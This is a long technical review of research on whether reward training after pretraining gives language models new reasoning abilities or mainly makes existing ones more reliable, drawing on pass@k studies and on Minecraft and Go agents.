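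Nobody knows $p$ in advance. Researchers sample $n$ answers to each problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and average the following estimate over all problems:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. If two of eight answers are correct and $k=4$, then 15 of the 70 possible sets contain no correct answer, so the estimate is $1-15/70\approx0.79$. Because it uses all eight answers, this estimate varies less from run to run than one based on only four.

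A model can improve at small $k$ and get worse at large $k$. In a hypothetical test with equal numbers of easier and harder problems, the base model solves the easier ones in 20% of attempts and the harder ones in 2%. Reward training raises the success rate on the easier problems to 80% and lowers it on the harder ones to 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
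| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 51% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 61% |

After reward training, the model is far better at solving problems in one attempt, but it solves fewer problems than before when given 256 attempts at each. It can still solve the harder ones, though only once in a thousand attempts.

### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models. The study tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six mathematics benchmarks, from school arithmetic to the AIME competition. It also covered programming and questions about images, where the starting models had already had some fine-tuning. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models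 caught up and usually overtook them.

In a run of their own, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and kept 821 for testing. These are the percentages solved:

| Training steps | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | Held-out problems, k = 1 | Held-out problems, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
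| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on held-out problems came in the first 150 steps, when the drop at $k=256$ was still under one point. Models trained with five other algorithms also ended within about two points of the base model at $k=256$, and three finished slightly above it. These runs are therefore better evidence that reward training makes few new problems solvable than that it must make the model unable to solve problems it could solve before.

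Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19, and its base model solved all of those plus four more. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved all but one of those.

Yue and colleagues then used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and 4 if, on average, the tokens were as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely ones. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model could easily have written them. They concluded that the base model already had all of the trained model's ways of reasoning. That is a broad conclusion to draw from this test, which used answers to only two problems.

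A much smaller experiment is consistent with them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reward training but solved afterwards. The original model solved each of them within 64 attempts.

Distillation from a stronger model's written answers had a different effect from reward training. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model at every $k$ that Yue and colleagues tested, so the base model had not reached the limit of what its network could do.

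They attribute this to pretraining, which makes success likely enough for the model to learn from but also keeps most of its attempts close to what it already does. Attempts that stray further usually fail, and training then makes them even rarer.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that correct guesses make base models look better than they are. They counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its written reasoning were correct, and had another language model judge each piece of reasoning several times.

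One paper compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained on reward. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew. By the stricter count, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

It may seem odd that a reward for the final answer should improve the reasoning. Wen and colleagues explain it with a short calculation. Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning. Sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages under GRPO are

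$$\bar A_{\text{sound}}=\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \bar A_{\text{flawed}}=-\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

If 20% of responses use sound reasoning ($p_c=0.2$), and sound reasoning reaches the correct answer 90% of the time ($\alpha=0.9$) while flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time ($\beta=0.1$), then sound reasoning has an average advantage of 1.46 and flawed reasoning −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, although Wen and colleagues accept that it could strengthen a bad habit that often leads to correct answers.

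Yue and colleagues had also considered guessing as an explanation. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. In school arithmetic, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six. The base models also caught up with the trained models in programming, where a program can hardly pass a whole set of tests by luck. Guessing probably inflates the base models' AIME scores, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

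A model's written reasoning may also be sound but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short at different points and measured how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. After they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, its answers depended less on the reasoning for 19 of them. On puzzles where the answer ended up depending little on the reasoning, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

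Reasoning reliably came to matter more on puzzles where accuracy rose by over 50 points. Yu and colleagues also added rewards for reasoning that the answer depended on and that another model could follow. The reasoning improved, and accuracy matched that of ordinary training. Rewarding correct answers is therefore compatible with informative reasoning but does not require it.

### Longer training and more kinds of task

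Yue and colleagues' run lasted 450 steps and covered only mathematics. *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, suggests that such runs may stop before the model has really begun to explore. According to Wen and colleagues, the paper reports new patterns of reasoning after longer training, but also some loss at large $k$.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, examined the ProRL models question by question. Four of them had worked on ProRL themselves. They allowed up to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark, and compared the second version of ProRL with its starting model:

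| Which model solved the question | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

Some of these differences are due to chance. A question that a model solves once in 4,096 attempts on average has a 37% chance of going unsolved in any given 4,096, so a few questions would switch between solved and unsolved even if the same model were tested twice. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and there were more than three times as many losses as gains.

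The 48 gains, 39 of them outside mathematics, are still evidence against the claim that reward training never takes a model beyond the starting model's practical range. On three kinds of puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model up to the largest number of attempts tested. More often, training made rare successes more common. On one hard graph-colouring task, single-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, single-attempt accuracy rose from 4% to 28%, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model had solved 40% of the questions and ProRL 30%.

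ProRL started from a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's written answers, so its comparison measures what reward training added to a distilled model rather than a base model. Wu and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the same set of problems using either worked solutions or reward. On Minerva, the reward-trained version scored higher with one attempt per problem (40.8% against 36.0%), but the solution-trained version scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%). Worked solutions can include steps that the model would seldom try, and reward training can reinforce those steps only when they appear in the model's own attempts.

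### Random rewards and leaked questions

Researchers can also test what a model learns from reward by changing the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, reported that some models improved even when the reward was random. Wu and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt that higher scores always reflect deeper reasoning.

Random rewards can improve some models even though they should cancel out, since a reward unrelated to the answer gives every answer an average advantage of zero. One possible reason is the clipping in GRPO and similar algorithms. Suppose clipping stops a token's probability from rising by more than 20% of its current value in one update. A token at 1% reaches that limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% never reaches it because it would have to rise to 108%. Random rewards could therefore favour tokens that the model already gives a high probability. That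 would help models whose usual outputs are good and harm those whose usual outputs are bad, which would explain why only some models benefit. The effect of Intuitor's reward for confidence depends on the base model in much the same way.

Some of the gain from reward training may also come from better formatting. Base models tested without examples often give their answers in the wrong form. Yue and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model went from 34.5% to 74.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in its first 150 training steps. Part of that increase may come from learning to put the answer where the checking program reads it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the gain from short training to formatting, and a modest further gain from longer training to better reasoning.

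The pretraining text may also have included the test questions and answers, in which case almost any training that makes the model more consistent could help it recall them. Wen and colleagues regard the 2025 AIME as free of this problem for Qwen2.5-32B, because it appeared after that model's training data ended. They can't tell whether MATH-500 is also free of it without knowing what the data contained.

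Leaked questions would distort both kinds of experiment. They could make a useless reward look effective, or help a base model recall an answer in one of its 256 attempts, which would make reward training seem to add less than it does. A random reward that improved scores on newly written problems would be much stronger evidence. The result is a good reason to test several families of models and include a random reward as a control, but it doesn't show that correctness is irrelevant to RLVR in general.

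### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the source of the improvement in the text the models wrote. They gave each model 16 attempts at each of 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reward training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then changed how the base model wrote its answers, without training it, to see how much of that gain they could recover.

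The first method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. If reward training only made the model's likely answers more likely, power sampling should work about as well.

On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reward training reached 84.4%. On the AIME problems, power sampling did no better than choosing the most probable token at every step. Part of the shortfall may be technical, since the share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. There is also a more basic reason to expect it. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, power sampling favours the wrong answer even more strongly, whereas reward training can favour the right one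 because it rewards correct answers.

The second method runs the base and trained models side by side. When their most probable next tokens differ, it uses the trained model's token; otherwise it samples from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens.

| Method | Accuracy on one attempt | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
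| The same, with the base model's top token wherever the two differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's token wherever the two differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

Starting the base model's response with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered about a third of the gain from training. The word presumably steers the base model towards text in which somebody works through a problem at length. The exact share is uncertain because the base model's own accuracy ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% across runs, and adding a second word ("Alright, I") lowered the score to 11.6%.

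The later choices contributed more than the opening, and they were hard to imitate with a rule. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, accuracy fell to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words rather than signs of reflection. The trained model seems to have learned which choice suits each point in a solution, which is a bigger achievement than picking up a new verbal habit.

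The 4% figure can be misleading because each borrowed token changes what the base model writes next. Answers with borrowed tokens averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248. On average, about 250 tokens per answer were borrowed.

With more attempts, the base model caught up as usual. At $k=256$, it solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. The combination solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is probably real, but its lead over the base model could be chance. The combination apparently kept much of the base model's variety and most of the trained model's accuracy. So the trained model had learned useful choices that don't show up in its own pass@256, although Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't prove it found solutions unavailable to the base model.

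### Long solutions from reliable steps

Small improvements in individual steps can have a large effect on a long solution. If a problem takes $M$ steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, its chance of getting them all right is $p^M$.

| Chance of getting one step right | Five steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% | about 1 in 29 billion |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
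| 90% | 59% | 12% |

A model that gets each step right 30% of the time would practically never solve the twenty-step problem, so it would never earn a reward on it. But it would often earn one on single steps. If practice on those raised its accuracy to 90% per step, it would solve the twenty-step problem about one time in eight, despite never having solved it during training.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea on invented systems of calculation that pretraining data was unlikely to contain. In one, a state is three letters standing for numbers from 0 to 25. Combining two states means adding them letter by letter and starting again from A after Z, so ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. The researchers trained models from three families only on one-operation questions, then tested them on questions with two to five operations.

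Of the longer questions that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it answered 22.6% correctly at least one time in eight afterwards. Its average accuracy on these newly solved questions was about 60%. Accuracy on single steps also predicted accuracy on whole questions well, as the formula implies. However, the Llama and Gemma models became worse after training at some single steps they had already mastered.

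This is good evidence that reward on easy tasks can make harder ones solvable. But "previously inaccessible" is too strong for some of the harder tasks, because failing 128 times is weak evidence that a model can't do something. Wang and colleagues give the example of the five-step problem with a 30% success rate per step, which they say 128 attempts would not solve. The overall success rate on that problem is 0.24%, which gives about a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and about 92% in 1,024.

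The formula also assumes that the model knows which steps to take. If it chooses the right plan with probability $q$, its chance of success is closer to

$$P=q\,p^M.$$

With $q=0.0001$, a model that carried out every step perfectly would still succeed only once in 10,000 attempts. The plan was easy in Wang and colleagues' questions because the model only had to repeat a familiar operation, and most of the models had already learned to follow instructions.

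Other experiments made the plan harder to find. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, then tested them on problems that required two skills together. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed to combine them. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, argues more optimistically that a model that can already apply two functions separately can learn through reward to combine them, applying one to the result of the other. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports results in tension with this. Its models had to solve several small algebra problems in a row, using each result in the next. Reward training substantially improved their performance on chains of three to five problems if they had first seen worked examples with two parts. Without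 such examples, they didn't improve at all, even though they had every individual skill.

The disagreement may arise because the starting models differed in how well they could already combine skills. Reward training can strengthen even a small initial ability, but a model that never combines two skills has no success to learn from. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough to teach a model to combine them. This gives developers a reason to include some multi-step tasks early.

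### What counts as new

This argument depends largely on how rarely a base model must produce a solution before the solution counts as new. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle it can write any text. If that were enough for a solution to count as already present, reward training could never add one. But a Go network with random weights also gives every legal move some probability. With roughly 250 legal moves on each of 150 turns, its chance of playing any particular game is about $10^{-360}$, and nobody would say that it already had AlphaZero's skill.

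Requiring the exact wording to be new goes too far in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues borrowed about 250 tokens per answer, none of which was the base model's first choice. Each therefore had a probability of at most one half, and the chance that the base model would have made all the same choices is below $10^{-75}$. But most of these choices were matters of wording, and the base model could have expressed the same mathematics in many other ways.

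A useful definition therefore has to specify a number of attempts, which resolves some of the conflict. A problem whose success rate rises from 0.24% to 17% counts as a new ability for Wang and colleagues, who allow 128 attempts and happened to see no success before training. It would usually count as an old one for Yue and colleagues, who allow 1,024. Both descriptions are accurate. Wen and colleagues' finding that reasoning became sounder is also compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that answers often came to depend less on the reasoning, because the two groups measured different things.

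Other disagreements are about facts. Yue and colleagues found sound reasoning behind most of their base model's rare successes, but Wen and colleagues found that much of their base model's apparent success on the AIME came from flawed reasoning. The two groups used different models and judges, and Yue and colleagues read solutions to very few AIME problems, so a larger check by human mathematicians could settle the question. Experiments on combining skills also conflict on whether reward can teach a model to combine skills when it has seen no examples of this.

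The number of attempts a model needs to solve a problem is more informative for the dispute about reward alone than whether its solution is called "new". Before receiving any reward, Qwen3-4B-Base solved about three in five AIME problems within 256 attempts. In Go, reward took AlphaZero from random to superhuman play. These language models had already gained most of their ability from pretraining, and reward mainly reduced the attempts needed for a solution from hundreds to a few.

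## Experiments that remove or vary pretraining

Comparing a language model before and after reward training shows only indirectly what pretraining contributed, because both versions had the same pretraining. Other experiments omit pretraining or change what the network learns from.

Pretraining could help in at least four ways. It can provide knowledge, such as how to make an iron tool. It can provide representations, internal descriptions of a screen or text that make the right action easier to work out. It can provide a starting policy that sometimes succeeds, so that there is some success to reward. It can also let people set goals in words. But it might do harm if a network that has learned to imitate people then fails to find better strategies.

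### The first log in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore a randomly generated world, mine materials and craft them into tools. To get a diamond, a player usually makes a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine the diamond. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Even getting the first log is hard for an untrained agent. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, point out that an agent already facing a tree has to attack it for 60 steps in a row to get a log. An agent with a 50% chance of attacking at each step would succeed on average once in $2^{60}$ attempts, or about once in $10^{18}$. At a billion attempts a second, one success would take an average of about 37 years.

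VPT learned from videos of people playing, which show the screen but not which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid contractors to play while software recorded their actions, and used 1,962 hours of this play to train a model that infers actions from the frames before and after them. The model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. They then used it to label about 70,000 hours of web videos with actions, and trained a policy to predict each player's next action from the frames so far, much as a language model predicts the next token.

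The pretrained policy was a poor player. It made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the contractors made 5.44. But it could chop down trees, so reward training had somewhere to start. Baker and colleagues rewarded each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, with more for later items, over 1.3 million ten-minute episodes. The result depended heavily on what the policy had learned beforehand:

| Training before reward | Reward | Progress |
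|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | Almost none | A few sticks, never reliable logs |
| Web videos | About 13 | Up to iron ore and furnaces |
| Web videos, then videos of early play | About 25 | Diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, diamond pickaxes in 2.5% |

Human players with the same goal and time limit found diamonds in 15% of episodes and made diamond pickaxes in 12%.

This is strong evidence that reward can be useless without a starting policy from pretraining. It also shows that the policy has to succeed occasionally at every stage. The agent trained on web videos alone learned to build furnaces but not to smelt iron in them, probably because the pretrained policy almost never did so even when it had the materials. Training on more videos of the first minutes of play was enough for the agent to learn to smelt iron.

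The policy learned some things in pretraining that didn't show in its play. Its play stopped improving about a third of the way through pretraining, but later versions still did better than earlier ones once Baker and colleagues had trained them further on a small set of examples. Testing a pretrained network can therefore underestimate how useful it is as a starting point for reward training.

### Diamonds without human data

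Baker and colleagues described tasks like theirs as impossible to learn from scratch with reinforcement learning. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports that an agent, DreamerV3, started from random weights and found diamonds without human data or a curriculum. It received rewards for milestones along the way.

While it plays, DreamerV3 trains a world model, which minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

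$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

The first loss penalises errors in reconstructing the screen and in predicting the reward and whether the episode continues. The second trains the model to predict its next internal description of the game, and the third makes those descriptions easier to predict. The policy then trains on 16-step sequences that the world model generates, while another network estimates the rewards that would follow.

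Every DreamerV3 agent in the experiment found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. This is the share of agents that ever found a diamond, so it isn't comparable with VPT's success rate per episode.

DreamerV3 is a clear counterexample to the claim that reward training needs human data to reach a distant goal in a complex world. It is less favourable to the claim that reward is a sufficient learning signal, because the paper finds that performance depends mostly on the unsupervised part of the world model's training. DreamerV3 learned by prediction, as pretrained networks do, but it predicted its own experience instead of the human data that pretraining usually uses.

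### Recorded play and no practice

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3. Unlike DreamerV3, which learned by playing Minecraft, Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of gameplay recorded by VPT's contractors and did not play the game until it was tested.

In the first of three training stages, a world model with 2 billion parameters learned to predict the recorded video from the players' actions. The same network then learned to imitate the players at 20 tasks and to predict a reward for completing each task. Finally, the policy trained on these predicted rewards in gameplay generated by the world model, with a penalty for moving too far from the policy learned by imitation.

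In 1,000 test episodes of 60 minutes each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. Because that is only seven episodes, the true rate for diamonds could plausibly be from 0.3% to 1.4%. Training on reward in the last stage improved on imitation most for the hardest items, so reward still helped after the agent had learned from people.

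Hafner and colleagues' comparison of starting points for imitation is the best of these experiments for judging representations. One policy started from random weights, another from Gemma 3 (Google's model for text and images), and a third from Dreamer 4's world model. Gemma worked better than random weights, and the world model worked better than Gemma, although Gemma had been trained with far more data and computing. Learning to predict what happens next in Minecraft apparently taught the network to represent what matters for playing it. However, the world model was also trained on the complete recordings, while the other two policies learned only from the parts relevant to the tasks, so some of its advantage may come from training on more of the game.

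The world model learned mostly from video without recorded actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model's predictions improved 85% or 100% as much as they did with all the actions, depending on the measure. In another test, they supplied actions only for the game's ordinary world and not for its two other dimensions, which look very different. Predictions in those dimensions still improved 76–80% as much as they did with all the actions.

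### Comparing the three routes

| | VPT with reward | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | 70,000 hours of web video and about 2,000 hours of recorded play | None | 2,541 hours of recorded play |
| Practice in the game | 194,000 hours | 1,400 hours | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Keyboard and camera, with shortcuts for crafting | Mouse and keyboard |
| View | 128×128 pixels | 64×64 pixels and a list of items held | 360×640 pixels |
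| Diamonds | Almost 20% of 10-minute episodes | Found by every trained agent | 0.7% of 60-minute episodes |

DreamerV3's success is compatible with the failure of VPT's agent with random weights because the two agents had different controls and learning algorithms. DreamerV3 could craft an item by choosing an action for it, while VPT's agent had to open a menu and drag the materials into place. Only DreamerV3 learned a world model. Finding out which difference mattered would require training DreamerV3 from random weights with VPT's controls.

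Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 outperformed VPT with a hundredth of the data. However, they compared it with the version of VPT that only imitates people, which obtained sticks in 53% of episodes. They also based the data comparison on all 270,000 hours of video that Baker and colleagues collected, but VPT used only about 70,000 of those hours after filtering. Dreamer 4 used about one twenty-eighth of that smaller amount, which is still a large reduction.

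VPT with reward training, which practised for the equivalent of 22 years, found diamonds far more often than Dreamer 4. These results suggest that human data and practice can partly replace each other. An agent can do without human data if it has plenty of practice and easier controls. It can also learn from good recordings without practice, but it then succeeds much less often.

These agents couldn't take a goal in ordinary English. VPT's policy receives no goal, though in a preliminary experiment Baker and colleagues gave it the videos' captions as an extra input, which made it weakly steerable. Dreamer 4 receives a code for one of its 20 tasks, and in the tests a fixed sequence of codes guided it towards diamonds. The XLand agent, which started from random weights, learned to follow goals written in a formal notation. An agent can therefore learn to pursue many goals without pretraining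 on text, but people have to state them in a form that its designers chose beforehand.

### How much a model must already have seen

Nobody knows exactly what is in the web videos used to train VPT or the text used to train most language models. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by generating all their training data. They trained small language models (100 million parameters) from random weights on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic problems and solutions, then trained them with reinforcement learning.

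Each problem asks for a quantity that depends on others, such as the total number of animals in part of a zoo, and its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations required. An answer passed only if every step and the final number were correct, so lucky guesses did not count.

In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. Zhang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train copies of the model on problems of different difficulty, with 200,000 samples for each. The pretrained model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations when given 128 attempts, but almost never solved problems with 15 to 20.

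On problems like those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, regardless of the difficulty of the problems used for it. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42%, both on those problems and on the harder ones. The gains disappeared when the problems used for reinforcement learning were too hard, as one would expect, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group is wrong.

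This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether reward makes new problems solvable. Yue and colleagues used mathematics and programming benchmarks, which resemble much pretraining text. Studies that found larger gains used invented tasks that pretraining had barely covered. The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm for ordinary language models, because researchers can't count how often the relevant problems occur in their training text.

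The second experiment tested how much of a setting a model must see in pretraining before reward can improve its reasoning there. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems with up to 20 operations in one setting but only two-operation problems in a second, and varied how common the problems from the second setting were. Reward training then used both settings equally, with problems of all difficulties.

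When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reward training failed to teach the model to reason in it. At 1%, the model learned to solve even problems with 20 operations in that setting. Its solutions to the harder problems often differed in structure from those it had seen in the first setting, so it was doing more than substituting new words into old solutions.

This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that pretraining supplies knowledge. The models with no exposure had learned arithmetic in the first setting and received about 100,000 reward samples from the second, but they could not combine the two. A person who could solve the zoo problems would have little trouble with the same problems about a school.

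The 1% threshold is still 100 million tokens out of 10 billion, and 10 million were not enough. The threshold probably depends on model size and the amount of reward training, so it would be a mistake to apply it to large models trained on web text. The finding that reward training needs some prior exposure is likely to hold more generally than the exact amount.

### Why Qwen gains more than Llama

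Alibaba's Qwen models improve far more under reward training than Meta's Llama models. In *Cognitive behaviors that enable self-improving reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) link this kind of improvement to ways of reasoning that a model already has.

A small calculation shows why such habits could matter. Suppose checking its work makes a model more likely to answer correctly, and one model checks in 20% of its answers while another checks in 0.1%. A group of eight answers contains at least one check 83% of the time for the first model and 0.8% of the time for the second. Reward can quickly make checking more common in the first model, but the second rarely produces an example to reinforce.

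The difference could come from mid-training, which is training by prediction on a narrower set of text, between general pretraining and reward training. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which Llama models, after mid-training on structured reasoning, did about as well under reward training as stronger Qwen models. This is better evidence than comparing the two families, which differ in many other ways.

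Zhang and colleagues' own experiments support the same explanation. They held total compute fixed and divided it between mid-training and reward training, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. Using mostly mid-training with a little reward training gave the best pass@1 on those problems. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, using mostly reward training worked better, but combining the two still beat reward training alone by 10.8%.

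These results are a reason to be cautious about claims based only on Qwen models, including several of the comparisons before and after reward training. A large gain may depend on reasoning text that Qwen's developers added and that another model lacks.

### Nine-by-nine Go and the penalty for leaving human play

So far, pretraining has mostly helped. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* that it can also limit a model. A network trained to predict text may learn which words tend to occur together instead of the reasoning that produced them, and reward training may then be unable to correct this. They point out that AlphaZero surpassed AlphaGo without training on human games.

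Since the two programs also differed in design, Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a small 9×9 board. One agent started from random weights and learned only from reward. Three others first learned to imitate games by the top 100 human players. One of these stopped there, and the other two then trained on reward, with a penalty for moving away from the policy they had learned by imitation.

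| Opponent of the reward-only agent | Reward-only agent's win rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100% |
| Imitation, then reward with a penalty of 0.1 | 66% |
| Imitation, then reward with a penalty of 0.5 | 92% |

Assuming no draws, these last two win rates correspond to leads of about 115 and 425 Elo points. The reward-only agent was the best player in the experiment.

The penalty makes it hard to blame pretraining, because it gave the pretrained agents a different objective. The reward-only agent was trained to win. The others were trained to win while also playing like the imitated policy:

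$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{reward}]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{human}})$$

For a single decision, the policy that maximises this objective plays each move $a$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{human}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$, where $r(a)$ is the expected reward. Suppose the imitated policy plays one move 99% of the time and another 1%, and that the usual move wins 50% of games while the rare one wins 60%. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the best policy without a penalty always plays the rare move. With the penalty, the best policy plays it only 2.7% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ and 1.2% at $\beta=0.5$.

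So even an agent that knew everything about these two moves would keep playing the worse one. A full game involves many such decisions, but the same kind of effect occurs. Han and colleagues' pretrained agents could have lost because of the penalty, even if human games had done them no lasting harm. Their results fit this explanation, since the weaker penalty made the contest much closer.

The experiment lacks a comparison with an agent that imitates people and then trains on reward without a penalty for departing from human play. Han and colleagues accept that, with unlimited training, such an agent could become as strong as the one that started from random weights. They included the penalty because developers of language models commonly use one to stop the model from producing gibberish that happens to earn reward. The experiment is a useful warning about that practice because it shows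 that staying close to human play can hurt performance, but it doesn't show that starting from human play does.

A similar penalty helped AlphaStar, adding 380 Elo points in the simplified StarCraft test. When Baker and colleagues removed such a penalty from VPT's reward training, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes and the agent got no further than crafting tables. The agent had apparently forgotten, while practising with wood, what it had learned from the videos about later steps.

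Pretraining on human examples probably matters less in Go than in Minecraft because an agent can more easily find success without it. Even a game of Go between two beginners has a winner. In Minecraft, the videos of human play contain skills that become useful only after many other steps, and the agent loses those skills unless something keeps its behavior close to what people do. This suggests strongly penalizing departures from human behavior while success is rare and relaxing the penalty later.

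### Answers without reasoning

Han and colleagues also wanted to compare the two approaches on language, but training a language model from scratch on reward was still too difficult. Instead, they started with a pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested whether further training on answers interferes with later reward training.

The task was to pick, from four options, the vector orthogonal to a given one. Two vectors are orthogonal if the products of their corresponding entries add up to zero. In the paper's example, the right choice for $[-2,-1,0]$ is $[0,0,2]$. The training and test sets had 100 questions each.

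| Training | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 88% | 89% |
| Correct answers, then reward | 100% | 80% |
| Reward only | 94% | 93% |

The correct answers came without any working. The model learned to state an answer directly and kept doing so during reward training, which therefore had no intermediate steps to improve. It answered every question it had practised correctly but did worse on new ones. The gap between 80% and 93% is probably real, but the gain from 89% to 93% could easily be chance with only 100 questions.

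This is good evidence against training a model on bare answers before reward training, but weak evidence against pretraining, because all three versions started from a pretrained model that could already solve most of the questions. Worked solutions can also have a very different effect from bare answers, as the distilled models in Yue and colleagues' tests showed.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

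Han and colleagues tested whether language models can apply familiar reasoning in a new form by asking six of them to program in two deliberately strange languages. Brainf\*\*k has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In Befunge, a program is a grid of characters, and execution can travel across it in any direction. The prompts explained all the rules and gave examples. The printing results below come from prompts with ten examples.

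| Task | OpenAI's o1 | The other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Brainf\*\*k: print two letters | 65% | 1–13% |
| Brainf\*\*k: copy five characters | 95% | 0–9% |
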